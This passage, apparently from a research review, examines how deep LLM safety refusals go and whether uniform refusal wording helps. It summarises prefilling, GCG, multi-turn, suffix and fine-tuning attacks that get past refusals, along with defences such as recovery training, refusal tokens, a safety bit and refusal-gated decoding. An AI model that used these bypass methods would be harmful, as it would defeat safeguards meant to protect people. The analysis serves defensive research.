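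But r is a ratio for the whole answer. Making only the first token 10,000 times less likely reduces r to 0.0001 and the push to about 0.02, even if every later token keeps its original probability. The penalty therefore allows the same shortcut as ordinary safety training. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found that models trained with the penalty alone changed mostly in the first few tokens, so DOOR's changes to later tokens probably come from its first term.

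Their second version, W-DOOR, gives more weight to the refusal tokens that a safety-trained model favours most strongly, such as "cannot". Its printed formula also appears to penalise each harmful token separately, which would remove the shortcut. W-DOOR suppressed later harmful tokens much better than DOOR did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the weights on the refusal tokens, but the separate penalties could also explain it.

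The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. In a multi-turn attack, a conversation moves gradually from harmless topics to a harmful request. Representation rerouting is an existing defence that disrupts the model's internal states when they become harmful.

| Training | Prefilling | GCG | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% |
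| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% |
| Representation rerouting | 33.8% | 4.5% | 21.3% |

W-DOOR puts extra weight on stock refusal words, yet it did better than recovery examples alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that those words are the main problem. Neither DOOR nor W-DOOR helped much against multi-turn attacks on this model, perhaps because the training data contained no long conversations. On Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks from 55.4% to 34.7%, while DOOR barely changed it.

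Zhao and colleagues conclude that resistance to prefilling is a reliable sign of general robustness, but representation rerouting is an exception in their own table. It was the weakest of these defences against prefilling and the strongest against the other two attacks, so depth within a single response is not the only way to make a model robust.

### How deep the new refusals go

A model may refuse almost every time after a harmful opening and still rank the harmful continuation second. Suppose it gives "sorry" a probability of 99.9% and the word that continues the harmful answer 0.05%. The loss on "sorry" is 0.001, so training has almost nothing left to correct, yet the harmful word may outrank the rest of the vocabulary. An attacker who controls how the software selects words can choose the harmful word instead of "sorry".

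*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2025) makes this objection to recovery training. It links the problem to predictable refusals, because a model can satisfy the loss by moving nearly all its probability to a few refusal tokens. It proposes training the model so that its ranking of likely words after a harmful opening, not just the top word, resembles the ranking in a safe response. In practice, the method limits how much attention the model pays to the harmful opening. This is one of the few arguments that connect uniform wording directly to a lack of depth, although the method doesn't vary the wording.

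Lyu and colleagues point out that even a model that has begun with a long refusal can slip into a harmful answer later, because it tends to continue whatever text came last. They consider greater depth helpful but insufficient, so they train the model to recover from harmful text anywhere in a response, using the cases it handles worst.

Safety training can affect later tokens without recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with DPO that presents the training data in stages. Across three models, staged training produced about three times as much total suppression of unsafe tokens. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO.

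Recovery training has worked less well against much longer harmful openings. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested models with this training on openings of up to thousands of tokens. At 500 tokens, the models refused about 40% of the time on average. Gemma-2-9B refused 47–61% of the time with the training, depending on the set of requests, and at most 1.3% without it. These figures may miss some refusals, since the researchers looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens. The training also failed to protect Gemma against AutoDAN, an attack that searches for fluent jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN succeeded on 94% of requests with the training and 92% without it.

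Brief fine-tuning on harmless data undid much of the deepening. After 50 steps on Alpaca, the deepened Gemma's refusal rate with 100-token harmful openings fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that their deepened Llama-2 withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original did but was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

A company that offers fine-tuning can instead protect the opening of the model's responses. Qi and colleagues added a strong penalty for changing the model's predictions of the first five tokens. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, attacks on Llama-2 succeeded 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. The penalty may also help against fine-tuning attacks that exploit formulaic refusals, but only if the company controls the training.

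### Checking again during the answer

The signal that a request is harmful often survives a successful attack. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that a model under a prefilling attack represented harmful requests as harmful just as strongly as when it refused them. Restoring this signal in the first half of the response brought back some refusals, while restoring it in the second half did almost nothing. Refusal therefore depended on more than the first token, but it was still determined fairly early in the response.

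Zhang, Estornell and colleagues use this surviving signal without retraining the model. At intervals, their software inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, which prompts the model to reconsider as if it were starting a new response. If the model begins to refuse, the software stops the answer. When the answer already contained 500 harmful tokens, this produced refusals on 79–94% of requests to Gemma-2-9B. The method reuses the model's ordinary opening refusals, so a stock phrase that only protects the start of an answer can also protect later parts if the model is given another chance to say it.

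A second version applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the inserted marker to decide whether to stop. It stopped at least 99.7% of the harmful answers in the same test and wrongly flagged 0.4% of XSTest's harmless requests. *J-Anchor* (2026) instead restores the model's internal refusal state. It reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks to at most 3.8% on three models and three sets of harmful requests.

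These checks protect models that a company runs on its own servers, but an attacker with a copy of the weights can run the model without the checks.

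## What uniform refusals are useful for

Software can easily recognise a refusal that looks the same every time, and developers can use this to measure, adjust and stabilise a model's decisions. Most of these uses need a uniform signal that the model is refusing, but that signal can be separate from the text the user reads.

### Refusal tokens

An early forum post, *Thoughts on refusing harmful requests to large language models*, proposed the idea behind refusal tokens, which is to start each refusal with a special marker that software removes before the user sees the response. The developer could use the marker's probability to find users whose requests came close to triggering a refusal. The developer could also make the model refuse whenever that probability passed a threshold, such as 50% for an offensive joke or 1% for instructions for a bomb. A model with a 99% chance of refusing would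 then refuse every time, provided that a refusal always follows the marker, whereas with ordinary sampling it would comply one time in a hundred.

Jain and colleagues tested refusal tokens on Llama-3 8B. Their training data included about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 harmless requests that resembled refused ones. Safety was only one of five reasons to refuse, which also included incomplete questions. Adding the token raised the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false refusals and is 1 for a perfect model, from 0.918 to 0.940. False refusals fell from 18.2% to 13.3%. Hardly any of the improvement was in safety, because the model already refused 99.2% of unsafe requests without the token, compared with 99.5% with it.

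The token also made decisions more consistent. When the model responded to each query five times, it made the same decision every time for 87% of queries with the token and 81% without it. But the text didn't always match the token. The judge counted 29 of the 1,048 responses that began with the refusal token as answers, and 46 of the 323 that began with the answer token as refusals. In many of the 29, the model was asked for its opinion, said it had none, and then summarised the evidence.

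Using a separate token for each refusal reason made the adjustment more precise. Lowering the threshold of a single shared token to 0.1 raised false refusals from 13.3% to 22.8%. Lowering the thresholds for only two of the five categories raised refusals in those categories by 5 and 8 percentage points, while false refusals stayed at about 12%.

### The explicit safety bit

The safety bit takes the same idea further by making the model's whole response depend on one variable. Feng and colleagues added it to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and tested three sets of harmful questions in four prompt styles. The average attack success rate fell from 24.1% to about 2.2%. Their abstract gives a range of 0–0.7%, but their detailed results include several rates of 2–4% and one of about 20%.

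The results on XSTest show how much the bit controls:

| Model | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8% | 42.0% |
| Network sets the bit | 32.8% | 99.5% |
| Developer sets the bit to refuse | 0% | 100% |
| Developer sets the bit to help | 95.2% | 39.0% |

The bit works very well as a switch, but it leads to far too many refusals, even of a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process. This over-refusal probably accounts for part of the low attack success rate. The added parts also reduced the model's score on a mathematics test from 36.1% to 24.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute partly to the lack of mathematics in their training data.

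The switch works with more than one stock phrase. Feng and colleagues drew the training refusals at random from twelve sentences, although eleven of these begin with "I". A developer could probably use more varied refusals, since the model only has to learn that one value of the bit means refusing.

### Whether one switch is one point of failure

When an attacker with the weights sets the bit to help, the model returns to roughly its original behaviour, as the last row of the table shows. This removes the protection that the bit added but not the weaker refusal training underneath. Users of a hosted service can't set the bit. An attacker could similarly place Jain and colleagues' answer token at the end of a request or the start of a response, so they say that a company should not let users enter it.

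Users who can't set the safety bit directly can still influence it through the prompt. On one of the three question sets, the model with the safety bit complied with about 3% of plain requests, but with about 20% when the attacker added a fixed piece of text to the end. The same text slightly reduced compliance in the original model, from 33.2% to 29.6%, and in a version fine-tuned only on helpful answers, from 6.4% to 5.8%. According to Feng and colleagues, the added text interfered with the part of the network that sets the bit. We would expect this from a single point of failure, because the rest of the model follows the bit even when it is wrong. On the other two question sets, however, the added text had almost no effect.

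Neither team ran a gradient attack aimed at the switch, which would be a much harder test. With a refusal token, such an attacker would only have to target one token instead of a list of refusal phrases. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could optimise text against the token, but point out that researchers have already studied such attacks in detail.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* argues that no single mechanism should be able to disable refusal. A developer can follow this principle and still have a switch. The forum post suggests training the model to refuse at least the most serious requests even when the marker is missing. The chance of refusal would then be at least as high as the marker's probability. Another safeguard is to give the model more than one chance to signal harm. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens*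 (2025) trains a model to output a special token at any point in a harmful response, so the model can still correct a mistake made at the beginning. The token is uniform, and the training leaves the surrounding text alone.

### The comparison of nine models

The claim that uniform wording itself improves security rests mainly on a 2024 study by Li and colleagues. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Vicuna project 510 prompts, ranging from requests for help with crimes to questions that a model couldn't answer truthfully. For each model, they calculated how often it refused and how often its responses began with one of its three most common refusal phrases.

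| Model | Three commonest phrases | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 93% | 94.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 87% | 87.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 84.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 79% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74% | 85.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 73% | 81.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 86.9% |

Claude 3 comes first in both columns, but the overall correlation is weak at 0.22, and without Claude 3 it is −0.18. Both Vicuna models were more uniform than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but refused less often.

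The uniformity measure also partly reflects the refusal rate. Li and colleagues divided the phrase counts by all 510 responses, so a model that refuses more often looks more uniform even if its wording doesn't change. The counts can also include responses that weren't refusals. One version of Vicuna-13B that they later fine-tuned used its three most common phrases in 476 responses but refused only 452 times. The study therefore didn't measure how much the wording varied among refusals alone.

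Even a strong correlation would not separate the effect of wording from the effects of the rest of a model's training. Claude 3 differed from the GPT models in its developer, data and training methods, and its direct refusals were about three times as long. The nine models also come from only four sources, and models from the same source share much of their training, so they provide far less evidence than nine independent experiments would.

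Li and colleagues then changed the wording by fine-tuning three models. In one method, they took 50 of a model's own safe responses, gave them all the same opening and trained the model on them for 50 passes. Refusal rates usually rose by a few points. But that much training on safe responses might make a model refuse more often whatever the wording, and the study had no control with varied openings. It also didn't test harmless requests, so some of the increase could be false refusals.

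Results from a second method suggest that other features of the training responses mattered more than the opening. Vicuna-7B trained on Claude 3's responses refused 92.9% of the prompts, compared with 86.7–88.4% for the versions trained on a standard opening. Yet it split most of its responses almost equally between "I apologize" and "I'm sorry", while each of the standard-opening versions used a single phrase at least 81% of the time.

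### Asking the same question many times

Uniformity has a clearer advantage in the decision to refuse than in the wording. If a model has probability p of complying with a request, and its responses are independent, the chance of at least one compliant response in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K.

| Chance of compliance per draw | 10 draws | 100 draws | 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
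| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 86% |

A model that chooses among fifty refusals is as safe here as one that repeats a single sentence, if p stays the same. But if training on varied refusals raises p from 0.1% to 0.2%, an attacker's chance of success within 1,000 draws rises by 23 percentage points. An ordinary test would be unlikely to detect such a small change in p. The risk is realistic, since varied refusal statements raised Mistral's compliance with plainly harmful requests from 1% to 10% in Kim and Kim's experiment.

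The formula is too pessimistic if it uses an average p for requests of unequal difficulty. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, drew 100 responses to each prompt from a small Gemma model. The model failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature zero and 7.6% at temperature 1. If every prompt had a 5.5% chance of failure per draw, 100 draws would produce at least one failure on 99.7% of prompts. If the model always failed on 5.5% of prompts and never on the others, repetition would not increase the number of prompts with a failure. A further test of four models found failures concentrated in a small group of prompts, so the actual effect of repetition lies between these two cases.

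Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, also found that instability varied greatly by subject. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, using 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, produced more than one kind of decision (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and those about self-harm were the most stable. Higher temperatures made decisions less consistent, but full compliance was least common at the highest temperature, possibly because the responses were less coherent. Nguyen and colleagues likewise warn that a model can refuse a request once but respond unsafely when someone repeats it.

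### How temperature changes the balance

Temperature can make uniform wording either an advantage or a disadvantage. Suppose a model refuses with probability 99%, and divides the remaining 1% equally among ten compliant opening tokens. Its refusals either all share one opening token or are spread equally over ten. If the first token settles the decision, the chance of compliance depends on the temperature as follows:

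| Temperature | One refusal opening | Ten refusal openings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 9% |

Low temperatures favour refusal or compliance, whichever has its probability concentrated on fewer openings, and high temperatures favour whichever has more possible openings. Varying the openings of refusals would therefore make them more stable at high temperatures and less stable at low ones. Most systems also discard the least likely tokens, which would reduce the compliance rates in the bottom row.

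At temperature zero, varied openings could reverse a decision. Suppose a model is 60% likely to refuse a borderline request and 40% likely to comply with an answer that begins with "To". If every refusal begins with "I", the software picks "I" and the model refuses. If the refusals are spread over ten openings at 6% each, the software picks "To" and the model complies.

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals are affected by the high temperatures that developers use to get more varied text, for example in fiction. Across seven models and 2,650 prompts, an average of 91.9% of refusals remained when the temperature was raised from zero to 2. More were lost with repeated sampling. In ten draws at temperature 2, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts refused at temperature zero, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that wasn't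 a refusal. At temperature 1, the range was 3.2–17.2%.

The method relies on predictable refusal wording. The software first generates a few tokens at temperature zero and compares them with a list of that model's refusal openings. If they match, it keeps generating and checks again at the end. If the text still matches, it returns the refusal. If either check fails, it discards the text and starts again at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2 to 98.3% and reduced the range for ten draws to 1.5–11.9%. It typically added only 2–4% to the response time for requests that the model doesn't refuse. A user who repeats a refused request normally gets the same refusal again, so the method makes the wording more uniform and the decision more stable.

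Software that recognises refusals by matching a list of phrases works less well when a model uses unexpected words. Qwen2.5-7B began 87 of its 91 refusals of one set of harmful requests with "I'm sorry, but I". Over all the prompts, however, the software missed 20.3% of that model's refusals, the highest share of the seven models. Most of the missed refusals, across models, changed the subject, objected to the request or declined in words that weren't on the list. Training a model to vary its refusals would presumably increase the share it misses.

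Howard and colleagues also found a way to rely less on wording. A simple classifier applied to the model's activations at the end of the prompt predicted almost perfectly whether the model would refuse at temperature zero. Using it alongside the list preserved about as many refusals and added at most 0.5% to the typical response time.

Neither version helps with harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature zero, and both preserve false refusals along with justified ones.

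### What varied wording would cost a product

Users benefit from knowing clearly when a model has declined. When three of Howard's team independently labelled 50 responses as refusals or not, any two of them agreed on only 82–90%. If researchers with written guidelines disagree that often, ordinary users will sometimes be unsure too. One reader of the forum post wanted an explicit flag so that users wouldn't have to infer a refusal from the text. A clear statement such as "I won't help with this" solves most of the problem, and its wording can vary. The risk comes from refusals that lack such a statement, like the explanation-only responses Kim and Kim tested.

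Consistency matters more in whether a model refuses than in how it words the refusal. Two customers who make the same request may not mind different wording, but they have reason to complain if only one gets an answer. Random variation in tone could still cause trouble if one customer gets a blunt refusal and the other a sympathetic one. A developer can avoid this by fitting the wording to the request instead of choosing it at random. OpenAI's safe-completion training already favours refusals that give reasons, so at least one large developer has accepted less uniform text in return for more helpful responses.

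Stock phrases are most convenient for monitoring. A company can count refusals by searching its logs for these phrases, or estimate the chance of a refusal by adding up the probabilities of common refusal openings at the first token. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) detects stock responses after a single generation step without a list of these openings.

But a common refusal phrase isn't necessarily a good predictor of refusal. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), "I can't" accounted for about 88% of refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled responses from a small Llama model. Given one prompt the model refused and one it answered, the probability of "I can't" was higher for the refused prompt only about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The classifier that Howard and colleagues trained on activations ranked more than 99% of such pairs correctly. The two studies used different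 models and definitions of refusal, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

A company that runs its own model can therefore monitor refusals through activations or a hidden token and let the visible wording vary. Businesses that build products on someone else's model often see only the text, and some may search it for stock phrases to detect refusals. If the wording changed, those searches would miss refusals, and the businesses would need a separate refusal flag from the model's developer.
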